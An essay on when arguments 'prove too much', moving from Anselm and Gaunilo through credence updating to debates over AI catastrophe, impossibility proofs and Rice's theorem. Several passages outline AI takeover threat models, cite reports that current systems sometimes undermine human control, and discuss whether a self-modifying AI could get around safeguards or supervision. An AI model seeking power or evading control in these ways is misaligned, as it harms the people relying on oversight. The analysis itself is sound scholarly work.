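# When arguments about superintelligence prove too much

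## What it means to say that an argument proves too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also lead to a false or absurd conclusion. Philosophers have raised this objection for centuries, usually as a relative of *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by showing that it has absurd consequences. The objection now comes up often in disputes about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Critics raise it against arguments that such an AI would cause catastrophe, that it is harmless or impossible, and that its builders ought to hurry.

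The classic example is the theologian Anselm's eleventh-century argument for the existence of God. Anselm defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. He reasoned that even a person who denies God's existence understands this phrase, so God exists at least in that person's mind. But existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the mind alone. If God existed only in the mind, people could conceive of something greater than God, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

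*In Behalf of the Fool*, a reply by Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, applies the same reasoning to a lost island said to be more excellent than every other country. Anyone who hears this description understands it, so the island exists in the mind. But existing in reality as well is more excellent, so if the island existed only in the mind, any real country would surpass it, which contradicts the description. The island must therefore exist in reality. Gaunilo thought it would be foolish to offer or accept such a proof.

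### Target, parallel and parity

Anselm's argument is the target argument, the one being challenged. Gaunilo's is the parallel argument, which has the same form and is meant to show that the reasoning leads to something false. Both terms come from *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe, 2008).

To show that an argument proves too much, a critic needs a parallel argument whose premises are at least as well supported as the original's, and for the same reasons. Sharing a form is not enough. "All whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air" has the same form as "all trout are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all trout breathe air". The false conclusion about trout does not count against the argument about whales, because nobody has any reason to think that trout are mammals. Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, describe this kind of comparison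 as an argument that two other arguments stand or fall together. A defender can reject the comparison only by finding a relevant difference, one that affects whether the reasoning works.

Anselm thought his reasoning did not apply to Gaunilo's island, because the island is merely better than all other countries, whereas God is greater than anything conceivable. He promised that if anyone could apply his reasoning to anything else, he would find the lost island and hand it over, "not to be lost again". Later writers removed the difference between the two cases by redefining the island. *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* (Speaks, 2005) sets Anselm's argument beside one about an island "than which no greater island can be conceived", and the two match line for line.

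In *Ontological Arguments*, Oppy compares the premises of the two arguments one at a time and finds none of Anselm's more acceptable than its counterpart in the island argument. A listener who understands the phrase about the greatest being also understands the phrase about the greatest island. If existing in reality would make the being greater, it would make the island greater too. The premise that whatever people understand exists in the understanding appears unchanged in both arguments.

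The philosopher Alvin Plantinga disagreed, because the qualities that make an island great have no maximum. Any island could be surpassed by one with twice as many palm trees and coconuts, so a greatest possible island is as incoherent as a greatest number. This is the right sort of reply, since one premise requires that the island can be conceived to exist in reality, and something incoherent cannot be. Oppy answers that the unbeliever Anselm set out to convince also regards a greatest conceivable being as impossible, and Anselm's argument contains nothing to change that person's mind. The difference Plantinga points out helps only someone who already has separate grounds for thinking the greatest being coherent. Parity between the two arguments can therefore hold for one audience but not another, depending on what each already has reason to accept.

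### Three things the charge can mean

Mizrahi observes in *On Proving Too Much* that logicians wrote surprisingly little after the nineteenth century about the charge that an argument proves too much. Mizrahi distinguishes three readings of the charge by what the accuser thinks is wrong with the argument.

The accuser may mean that a premise is false. Suppose Anselm's argument is valid. The island argument has the same form, so it is valid too. Its conclusion is false, and a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. Mizrahi infers that one of Anselm's premises must also be false. This inference depends on parity, because the island argument's false premise might concern only islands. Gaunilo himself suspected a premise common to both arguments. He doubted that understanding a description puts the thing described in the mind in any sense that matters, and if he was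 right, both arguments fail.

Someone who is sure that Anselm's premises are true will conclude that his argument fails because its form is invalid. If his premises are true, then by parity so are the premises about the island. But the island does not exist, so reasoning of this form has led from true premises to a false conclusion.

The accuser may instead mean that the support is inconclusive. Mizrahi states this reading only in general terms, but it can be applied to the island. Suppose Anselm had argued more modestly that the idea of a supremely great being makes sense, that such a being would be greater if it were real, and that these facts count somewhat in favour of its existence. The same considerations count just as much in favour of the island's existence, yet nobody would go looking for the island because of them. So they are too weak to settle the matter in either case. On this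 reading, the parallel argument's conclusion need only be implausible, and the target argument fails as a proof but may keep some value as evidence.

This last reading fits most arguments about future AI, because few are meant as strict proofs. Someone who claims only that catastrophe is likely has not made a logical error if a similar argument once led to a false prediction, since reasoning that is usually right will sometimes be wrong. Repeated false predictions would be more serious.

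On any of the readings, a successful parallel shows that something is wrong with an argument but may not show where the fault is. Speaks calls this "a bit unsatisfying". For example, according to Oppy, even philosophers who think Anselm's argument plainly fails do not agree on why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* reports Bertrand Russell's remark that it is much easier to be persuaded that such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. Juthe adds that the fault may lie in an unstated premise, so an argument can look valid and have only true stated premises, yet still be refuted by a good parallel.

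### A false parallel and an absurd conclusion

People sometimes say that an argument proves too much when they mean only that they find its conclusion absurd, which is a different complaint and needs different evidence.

The island example gives Anselm a reason to doubt his argument because he agrees that there is no such island. An atheist who told him that the argument must be wrong because God does not exist might be right, but would give him no such reason, since God's existence is the point in dispute. Older definitions of the charge required this kind of agreement. Richard Whately, whom Mizrahi quotes, wrote that an argument proves too much when it proves "besides the conclusion drawn, another, which is manifestly inadmissible". J. W. Gilbart wrote in 1857 that the further points must be ones that neither disputant accepts.

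The two complaints also have different consequences. If a conclusion is absurd, it is false, and no better argument will make it true. Showing that a parallel argument reaches a falsehood discredits only the reasoning. Juthe says explicitly that this method refutes an argument but not its thesis. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses the claim that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence. The same reasoning would mean that nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. This comparison refutes the argument without showing that God doesn't exist.

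An argument can prove too much and still have a true conclusion, as an example from a reader of the blog shows. Someone argues that slavery is wrong because some masters beat their slaves, and an opponent answers that marriage would then be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. Another reader repaired the argument by adding that slaves could not leave, whereas a spouse can leave a violent marriage. At least where divorce is possible, the added premise does not apply to marriage, so the opponent's objection no longer works.

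The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* distinguishes three kinds of absurd consequ​ence: those that contradict themselves, those that are false, and those that are merely implausible or odd. The conclusion that AI will wipe out humanity contains no contradiction, and nobody can check it against the facts because it concerns the future. A critic who calls it absurd is therefore relying on its implausibility. That can be a good reason for doubt, but how much doubt it justifies depends on the strength of the premises.

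A crude argument for alarm is that people should expect advanced AI to kill everyone because nobody can rule it out. One critic calls this science fiction. Another points out that nobody can strictly rule out that the next vaccine or particle accelerator will kill everyone either. The second objection gives even people who fear AI a reason to drop this argument, but it doesn't affect any better argument for that fear.

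### The arguments about AI

The better arguments mostly follow a pattern that Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be very bad for humans, about as bad as an empty universe.
3. Such systems could take control of the future from humans.

Grace supports the opening step by noting that systems which pursue goals are commercially useful, and that training may produce them even when nobody intends it. The step about bad goals rests partly on the lack of any known procedure for giving a powerful system exactly the goals its developers want. It also rests on the observation that control over resources helps with almost any aim, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to compete with humans for it. A bad goal can also look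 good for a while. An AI whose only objective was company revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue at everyone's expense. A system might take control quickly, by improving itself until it was far more capable than its makers, or slowly, by accumulating wealth and power.

If all three steps hold, the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. None of the steps requires the AI to be conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the belief that consciousness is required as a common misconception.

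Grace wrote the outline to look for weaknesses in it. One concerns the word "goal". A system might reliably tidy a house or run someone's social media without searching for new ways to get its result or trying to gain power to achieve it. If commercial pressure favours such systems, the first step of the argument could be true in a sense that doesn't support the second. The argument also works only if AI goals differ from human values by a wide enough margin, since humans differ from one another in their values and still live together tolerably. Nobody knows how wide that margin is.

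Speakers in public debate often shorten this argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of steps, attributes 14 chains of roughly this form to 12 speakers. Another six chains, from four speakers, follow a shorter argument: a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, humans could not control it, and so they would be exposed to catastrophe. This shorter version proves too much because it also applies to infants, who cannot control their vastly more intelligent parents, yet most infants come to no harm at their parents' hands. A gap in intelligence is enough to make the weaker party vulnerable. To show that disaster is probable, the argument also needs a premise about what the stronger party wants, which Grace's second step supplies.

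Direct evidence covers only part of the case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that today's systems, in certain scenarios, use their limited ability to undermine human control. It treats this as evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The rest of the case has to come from argument, so the quality of the argument matters a lot.

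The case that superintelligence could benefit people starts from the same expected abilities. Millions of copies of AI systems that surpass Nobel laureates in most fields could do research themselves and speed up the discovery of cures and other useful knowledge. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

### Credence and expected value

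These arguments conclude that something is likely or unlikely, so judging them requires the idea of a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten has a credence of 0.1 in it. A reasonable credence need not be close to 0 or 1. The researcher Rose Hadshar concluded in a 2023 review, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In other words, Hadshar found little to justify a credence very close to 1 in either claim.

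Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by the probability we assign to it. Suppose a safety measure has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0, or 100 lives, so it ranks above a measure that is certain to save 80. The calculation sets no lower limit on the probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives, with an expected value of 1,000 lives, ranks above both. Larger payoffs at lower probabilities lead to Pascal's mugging, in which a vast but extremely improbable payoff dominates the calculation.

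## How to test the charge

A reader of Slate Star Codex imagines a father telling his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that this proves too much, because Martin Luther King was a criminal too, and he would not have been a bad influence. Five steps are enough to judge her answer:

1. Write out the premises of the target argument, including any that its author left unstated.
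2. Build the parallel by changing the subject and leaving everything else alone.
3. Compare the premises pair by pair to see whether the two arguments have parity.
4. Ask how sure we are that the parallel's conclusion is false.
5. Let the defender name a relevant difference or narrow a premise.

The father said only that the boyfriend is a criminal. He also needs the premise that criminals are bad influences, and once he writes it down he has to decide whether he means all criminals or most of them. If he means all, the daughter's parallel argument is that King was a criminal, all criminals are bad influences, and so King was a bad influence. Both arguments use the same general premise, so the father cannot accept it in one and reject it in the other. The premise about King is at least as secure as the one about the boyfriend, since King's convictions are on public record.

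The daughter and her father both feel sure that King was not a bad influence. Another reader thought he would have been a bad influence in some ways, because he expected too much of non-violence, so that reader finds the parallel less convincing.

The father can now narrow his premise to say that criminals are bad influences more often than other people are. King isn't a counterexample to that, but the boyfriend's record is then only evidence that he is a bad influence, not proof. Or the father might say that the two men differ because King broke unjust laws to protest them, while the boyfriend robs liquor stores.

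If the father names a difference, he has to add it to his argument. The original argument is no better than before, because it did not mention motives. The new argument has a general premise about people who commit crimes for gain and a second premise that the boyfriend is one of them. A criminal record was enough to support the old premise about the boyfriend, but it does not show that he committed a crime for gain. If the father does not know what the boyfriend did, he cannot use the difference.

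Without this requirement, a defender could dismiss every parallel, because any two cases differ somehow. The extra premise also adds uncertainty. Suppose the father's credence is 0.7 that people who commit crimes for gain are bad influences, and 0.5 that the boyfriend commits crimes for gain. If the two are independent, his credence that both are true is 0.35. The daughter can also look for another parallel that shares the new feature.

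The same rule applies when a critic compares humans facing a superintelligence to infants facing their parents. A defender who answers that parents love their children has added the premise that the AI would have no such concern for humans, and has to give reasons for it.

One reader of the blog dislikes the tactic because the honest reply is often a subtle distinction that an audience will take for an excuse. Stating the distinction as a premise helps, because the audience can then ask whether it is true.

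### Slavery, marriage and parenthood

The comparison between slavery and marriage goes back at least to 1850, when the American educator Henry Coppée used it in a rhetoric textbook to illustrate proving too much. In his example, a master beats a slave to death, and someone infers that a system that allows this is evil. Coppée replied that the same inference would condemn marriage and parenthood, because husbands and fathers have killed in the same way. He added that every human system contains evils, and that people who attack them with invalid arguments hurt their own cause.

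Whether the two arguments are parallel depends on what "allow" means. If a system allows whatever sometimes happens within it, then slavery, marriage and parenthood all allow murder, and Coppée was right that this is no reason to condemn them. But an opponent of slavery could mean that it gives masters a power to use violence without legal restraint. The arguments would then be parallel only if marriage and parenthood also depended on such a power.

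A North Carolina court had considered nearly the same comparison 21 years earlier. John Mann had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia for a year, and when she ran from a punishment for some small offence, he shot and wounded her. A jury convicted him of assault and battery, and he faced a five-dollar fine. On appeal, the state's Attorney-General likened masters to parents, tutors and the masters of apprentices, whose right to use force has legal limits.

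In *State v. Mann* (1829), Ruffin overturned the conviction and rejected the comparison, writing, "There is no likeness between the cases". He reasoned that a parent's authority exists for the child's happiness, so a parent relies mainly on teaching and uses moderate force only to support it. Slavery, he argued, exists for the master's profit and security and for public safety, and nobody could convince a slave that he had a natural duty to labour for those ends or that doing so would make him happy. Ruffin concluded that only "uncontrolled authority over the body" could secure the slave's obedience. He admitted that this was harsh and that everyone must repudiate it as a matter of moral right, but held that courts could not separate such power from slavery without ending slavery.

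The relevant difference is that slavery, if Ruffin was right, could not survive if the state punished masters for beating their slaves, whereas the state can punish parents for beating their children without ending parenthood. Ruffin did not discuss husbands, who then had considerable legal power over their wives, but marriage has continued without that power and so does not depend on it.

The evidence is stronger because it comes from a judge who was ruling in a master's favour. Harriet Beecher Stowe used the opinion in *What Is Slavery?*, a chapter of her *Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin*, to show that slave law served the security of masters and not the welfare of slaves. She also described a case from 1800 in which a slaveholder sued a man for beating his slave. The court refused redress because the beating had not reduced the slave's value.

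The argument against slavery still needs a repair, because Coppée's version of it concerns a killing. According to 児玉's Japanese study of Ruffin's opinions, *19世紀前半のノースカロライナ州に見る奴隷所有者の権利*, Ruffin held in State v. Hoover, ten years after the Mann case, that masters must not kill their slaves. A better premise is that slavery depends on leaving masters free to use severe violence short of killing. The Mann opinion supports that premise, and nothing comparable is true of parenthood. Coppée's charge therefore succeeds against the textbook's wording of the argument, but it fails against the version that an opponent of slavery had good reason to make, because the parallel with parenthood does not hold there.

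### How far credence should fall

When a parallel does have parity, either the premises are false or the absurd result is true after all. How much we should doubt the premises or accept the result depends on how credible each was at the start.

Suppose the father has a credence of 0.7 in P, the claim that anyone who breaks the law is a bad influence, but only 0.1 in Q, the claim that people who drive slightly over the speed limit are bad influences. He formed these opinions independently and never noticed that P entails Q. His daughter now points this out, which rules out P being true while Q is false.

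| Combination | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| P and not Q | 0.63 | 0 |
| Q and not P | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The three remaining combinations had a total credence of 0.37. Dividing each credence by 0.37 makes them add up to 1 again while keeping their proportions. The father's credence in P falls to 0.07/0.37, or about 0.19, and his credence in Q rises to 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27.

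Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad defend this method in *Learning From Conditionals* (2019) and give a general formula. If *a* is the starting credence in P, and *p* is the starting credence in Q assuming P, the new credence in P is *ap*/(*ap* + 1 − *a*). They prove that P always becomes less credible and Q more credible, provided none of the starting credences is 0 or 1. Some philosophers find it implausible that learning "if P, then Q" should always count against P. Eva and colleagues reply that the conditional rules out some of the ways P could have been true.

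The result depends heavily on how absurd Q is. Suppose the daughter had instead pointed out that P implies that everyone who dodges train fares is a bad influence, a claim the father finds strange but gives a credence of 0.4. His credence in P would fall only to 0.28/0.58, or about 0.48, and his credence in the claim about fare dodgers would rise to about 0.69. If she had used King, and the father had a credence of 0.001 that King was a bad influence, his credence in P would fall to about 0.002.

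These figures apply if the father had seen no connection between P and Q. If he had partly seen it, so that his credence in Q assuming P was already 0.5, his credence in P would fall only to about 0.54. If he had already known that P entails Q, his daughter would have told him nothing new, and his credence in P should not change. People who have already taken a well-known parallel into account should not lower their credence again when someone repeats it.

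He might also doubt that the two cases are alike, since speeding may not be breaking the law in the sense he meant. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.8 that speeding counts. He would put P at 0.19 if it does and leave it at 0.7 if it doesn't, so overall he should put P at 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.7, or about 0.29.

The calculation also requires P to guarantee Q. Eva and colleagues note that people who hear "if you smoke, you'll get lung cancer" normally understand only that smoking raises the risk, so a person could still smoke and not get cancer. Similarly, a critic who shows only that an argument's premises make an absurd result more likely has not ruled out "P and not Q", and so has not justified the whole fall from 0.7 to 0.19.

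Other evidence can reverse the effect. In an example from critics of the method, Harry thinks his friend Sue probably failed an exam, and is surprised to see her buying a ski outfit. He then learns that if she passed, her father will take her skiing. Harry sensibly becomes more confident that she passed, but the critics thought the method would make him less confident. Eva and colleagues show that, given plausible starting credences, the method makes him more confident once he takes the outfit into account. Similarly, a strange consequence can support the premises that lead to it if there is separate evidence that the consequence is true.

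### What happens to the conclusion

Mizrahi quotes Coppée as saying that when an argument also proves something absurd, "the first conclusion is invalidated". The father's case shows why that is too strong. Let C be his conclusion that the boyfriend is a bad influence. If P is true, C is certain, because the boyfriend breaks the law. If P is false, the father would still give C a probability of 0.2 on other grounds, whatever he thinks about speeding. His starting credence in C is therefore 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76.

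After the parallel about speeding, his credence in P is about 0.19 and his credence in C is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.2, or about 0.35. The daughter has cut it by more than half without giving him any reason to think well of the boyfriend. Even the parallel about King, which reduces his credence in P to almost zero, would only lower his credence in C to about 0.2.

To push it lower she needs a different kind of evidence, such as that the boyfriend has persuaded her to go back to college. In *Good and Real*, which a reader quotes on Slate Star Codex, Gary Drescher calls this countering an argument, as opposed to invalidating it. Countering means giving a separate argument for the opposite conclusion, and Drescher holds that firmly rebutting a false conclusion requires both countering and invalidating the argument for it.

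### Rejecting the premises or accepting the result

The father reasonably responds differently to the speeding and fare-dodging examples. After the speeding example, he thinks it most likely that P and Q are both false (0.73), so he should give up his premise. After the fare-dodging example, the most likely combination is that both are true (0.48, against 0.31 for both false), so he has more reason to accept the odd result. When the starting credences are independent, which of these two combinations is more likely depends only on whether P was more credible than the denial of Q. His credence in P was 0.7, which is lower than his 0.9 that speeding drivers are not bad influences but higher than his 0.6 that fare dodgers are not.

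The philosopher G. E. Moore made the same kind of comparison in reply to sceptics, who argue that nobody knows anything about the world outside the mind. In one of their arguments, the first premise is that if you know you have hands, you also know that no demon is deceiving you into imagining them. The second is that you cannot know there is no such demon, and the conclusion is that you do not know you have hands. Moore accepted the first premise but argued that you do know you have hands, and therefore know that no demon is deceiving you about them.

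Both arguments are valid, so we can't choose between them by logic alone. Moore decided by asking which starting point is more certain. Bertrand Russell had argued that nobody knows for certain things like "this is a pencil." Moore found four assumptions behind Russell's view, and he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than he was of any one of them. Lemos's *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition* places this method in a tradition of using ordinary knowledge as data for testing philosophical theories.

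Moore also offered a direct proof that external things exist, by holding up one hand and then the other. In *Philosophical Papers*, Moore (1962) sets three conditions for such a proof: the premise must differ from the conclusion, the prover must know the premise to be true, and the conclusion must follow from it. A sceptic will say the proof fails the second condition, because whether anyone knows such things is the point in dispute.

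Philosophers still disagree about how far Moore's reply extends. In *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, Kelly (2005) asks when a person may refuse to accept an argument that seems flawless, and when refusing is dogmatic. Kelly defends keeping judgements about particular cases when they conflict with general principles. In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Rinard rejects that policy and disputes Moore's idea that common-sense claims are more plausible than philosophical ones.

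The reply is strongest when we are as sure that the odd result is false as we are that people have hands. Few beliefs about superintelligence are that certain. A critic with a credence of 0.9 that AI will not cause a catastrophe can still reasonably reject an argument for catastrophe whose premises warrant a credence of only 0.7, even before allowing for undiscovered errors. But premises that warranted 0.95 would outweigh the critic's confidence.

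The critic's 0.9 also needs independent support. The philosopher Crispin Wright illustrates the problem with identical twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. John sees a girl who looks like Jessica, decides that she is Jessica, and infers that she is not Jocelyn. The inference is valid but gives him no new reason to rule out Jocelyn, because the girl's looks were evidence that she was Jessica only if he could already rule out her twin. Likewise, if a critic's only reason for confidence that AI will be safe is that the argument for catastrophe must be wrong, the critic cannot use that confidence to show that the argument is wrong.

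## Mathematical proofs that human-like or safe AI is impossible

Proofs about AI are good cases for testing whether an argument proves too much, because their authors have to write out most of their premises. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can create human-like AI by training it on data in any realistic amount of time. Their proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of human behavior and use any machine learning method, including those not yet invented.

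Ingenia's task, called AI-by-Learning, is to turn these examples into a program that behaves roughly like a person. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, and the pairs come from a distribution *D*, which fixes how often each one occurs. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* contains the ones that a person might show in situation *s*. The program *A* must fit within a memory limit *K* and satisfy this condition:

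Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a situation drawn at random. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance. If people might do any of three things out of ten, a program that picks at random will do something human-like 30% of the time. The last term is a small margin above chance, which may shrink as *n*, the number of bits needed to describe a situation, grows. For example, a margin of 1/*n*² is enough, which is one in a million for situations of 1,000 bits. Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its success rate does not shrink too quickly either.

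A problem is intractable if no method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Small cases may be easy, but larger ones soon take impractically long. To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in it is a string of *n* bits paired with one extra bit, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program below a given size predicts the extra bit perfectly, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which, and a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable.

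Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this second problem too:

1. Treat each string as a situation and each extra bit as a behaviour, and give the examples to Ingenia's method.
2. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

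If a perfect program exists, at least some runs of Ingenia's method should produce a program that beats chance, but no run will if no such program is possible. The method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that does not capture human behaviour even approximately.

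### The ImageNet parallel

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the same proof would also show that learning to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable. If we replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with labels, every step of the proof still holds, because its only assumption about *D* is that a computer can quickly generate examples from it. Yet a neural network learned to classify ImageNet pictures well in 2012.

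Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, learning to tell pictures of below-average brightness from brighter ones. This is easy for pictures of any size, since a program only has to average the pixels. The example therefore avoids an objection that a defender might raise to the ImageNet example, that ImageNet is a fixed collection while the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with size.

Parallel arguments often leave the fault unlocated, but this one led Guerzhoy straight to it. *D* has two meanings in the proof. In the description of Ingenia's task, it is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance happens to supply, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that this problem has "no special connection to human cognition". Step 1 therefore takes a method that only has to work on human data and applies it to other data, where it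 might fail. With the missing premise written in, the argument is:

1. A fast method for learning human behaviour would also learn any other data that a computer can quickly generate.
2. No fast method can learn all such data.
3. So no fast method can learn human behaviour.

The proof supports the second premise, which Guerzhoy describes as well known since the 1980s. The first premise has no support, and its counterpart about photographs is false, since a network that can learn to recognise dogs may be useless for breaking codes. Human behaviour also has structure that a learner can exploit. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

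The same confusion between a family of problems and one member of it can arise with any intractability result. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, such a result rules out a method that is fast on every instance, but a particular instance may contain a regularity that makes it easy. Guerzhoy's example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Computer scientists believe this is intractable in general, but it is easy when each clause has only two terms.

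Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Ingenia's task is intractable, real engineers' task must be too, because Ingenia has perfect data and a very low standard to meet. But Ingenia's task is harder in one respect, because the proof requires a method that works on any distribution. The proof therefore doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for learning from people.

### Attempts to rescue the theorem

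The proof makes no use of the variety of human behaviour, so a defender who cited variety as the obvious difference from photographs would need a new proof that varied human behaviour is hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that a person can play chess, work out why an opponent left the room angry, and later use the episode in a novel. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) restates the theorem and allows that AI may predict human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", which could include classifying photographs.

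One way to attempt this is to note that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including some whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy considers someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key, but neither could another person, so failing to do so would hardly make a machine less human-like. The theorem's standard is also an average over situations, so a few unpredictable activities would not bring a program down to chance if it did well on the rest.

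Van Rooij and Guest do not mention Guerzhoy's objection. The researchers who published the theorem do not appear to have answered it elsewhere, although the objection has since been published in the same journal as the theorem.

Their claims about existing systems are also hard to reconcile with what language models can do. The theorem only requires a system to do slightly better than chance, and van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing systems fail even at this. But a random string of characters is almost never something a person would write, and the models of 2026 answer questions, hold long conversations and write working programs. They therefore beat chance by an enormous margin across a wide range of situations. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that the likeness to humans disappears under rigorous testing. Such tests can show that models differ from people, but a model can differ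 in many ways and still do far better than chance.

They also predict that any such AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations, which could be true and matter very little. According to Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, they estimate that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. A system that went wrong in only one in a billion of them would still go wrong in about 10²⁶¹. Gyges answers that almost all of these situations are nonsense that would never come up, and that similar reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect.

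The theorem also rests on unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems have solutions that are fast to check but not fast to find. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses evolution to question whether AI sceptics may take P ≠ NP for granted. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or evolution was exponentially lucky. This counts against the broad claim that creating human-like cognition is intractable. It counts less against the narrower claim about training on data, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour and had billions of years.

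The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues gives no reason to think that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy does not claim that it will, and agrees with them that nobody has proved that it must.

It would be a similar mistake to infer from the no-free-lunch theorems that no machine could be good at learning in general. According to the theorems, any two algorithms perform equally well when we average over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has to label three objects 0 or 1 and has seen the correct labels for two of them. Among all possible labellings that fit what it has seen, the third object is 0 in half and 1 in half, so every rule for guessing does equally well. The same reasoning would show that people can't learn either, since they would also do no better than guessing on this average. The average gives equal weight to every possible problem, and most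 of those have no pattern to find. As Gyges notes, the problems people want to solve do have patterns and often resemble one another. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits them to natural images. The theorems do show that no learner can be better than the others at every problem, so "general" intelligence has to mean something more modest.

### Rice's theorem and AI safety

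Some arguments that AI cannot be safe also start from a theorem about all programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. For any program *M*, we can write a new program that runs *M* and then, if *M* stops, does something dangerous. If the new program is otherwise harmless, it is safe exactly when *M* runs forever. A procedure that could recognise every safe program could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

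Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that gives the right answer about every program. It still allows a proof about one program, and a checker that is always right when it answers but sometimes replies "don't know". It is therefore crude to infer from the theorem that nobody can ever show an AI to be safe. The theorem also covers the software that flies aircraft, and engineers do prove things about particular flight programs. Suppose a program steers a rudder, and its last step before sending each command is to reduce any angle above 20 degrees to 20. Anyone who reads that line can prove that the program never commands a larger angle, however complicated the rest of the code is.

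*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a more careful argument. It grants that someone could verify a fixed system at one moment, but holds that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe afterwards. This follows from applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe through a rewrite. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

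The rudder program is a counterexample to the first part of that conclusion. If it can rewrite all of its code except the final line, its behaviour may keep changing indefinitely, but it will never command more than 20 degrees. Gumbau Mezquita treats such safeguards as sacrifices, and would say that protecting a line gives up the open-ended self-modification that makes a system general. If a general system must be able to modify every part of itself, the conclusion follows, but it does not apply to an AI that can redesign everything except a protected part. Whether a very capable AI could get around the protection is an engineering question outside the scope of Rice's theorem.

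Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not supervise a general one, because any AI able to audit it would have to be general too and would need its own supervisor. But designers could require an AI to supply a proof of safety with each change it makes. A short, simple program can check such proofs even if it could never find them.

Other researchers want to avoid the problem by building systems that are easier to check. Gumbau Mezquita describes a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict advanced AI to finite designs that always halt, so that someone could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita objects that systems would still have to be checked one at a time, with no guarantee covering all of them. Checking one system may be enough for a developer who has only one to release. The number of cases is a bigger obstacle. A program that takes 100 bits of input has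 about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A system is checkable in practice only if its structure makes most of those tests unnecessary, as the last line of the rudder program does.

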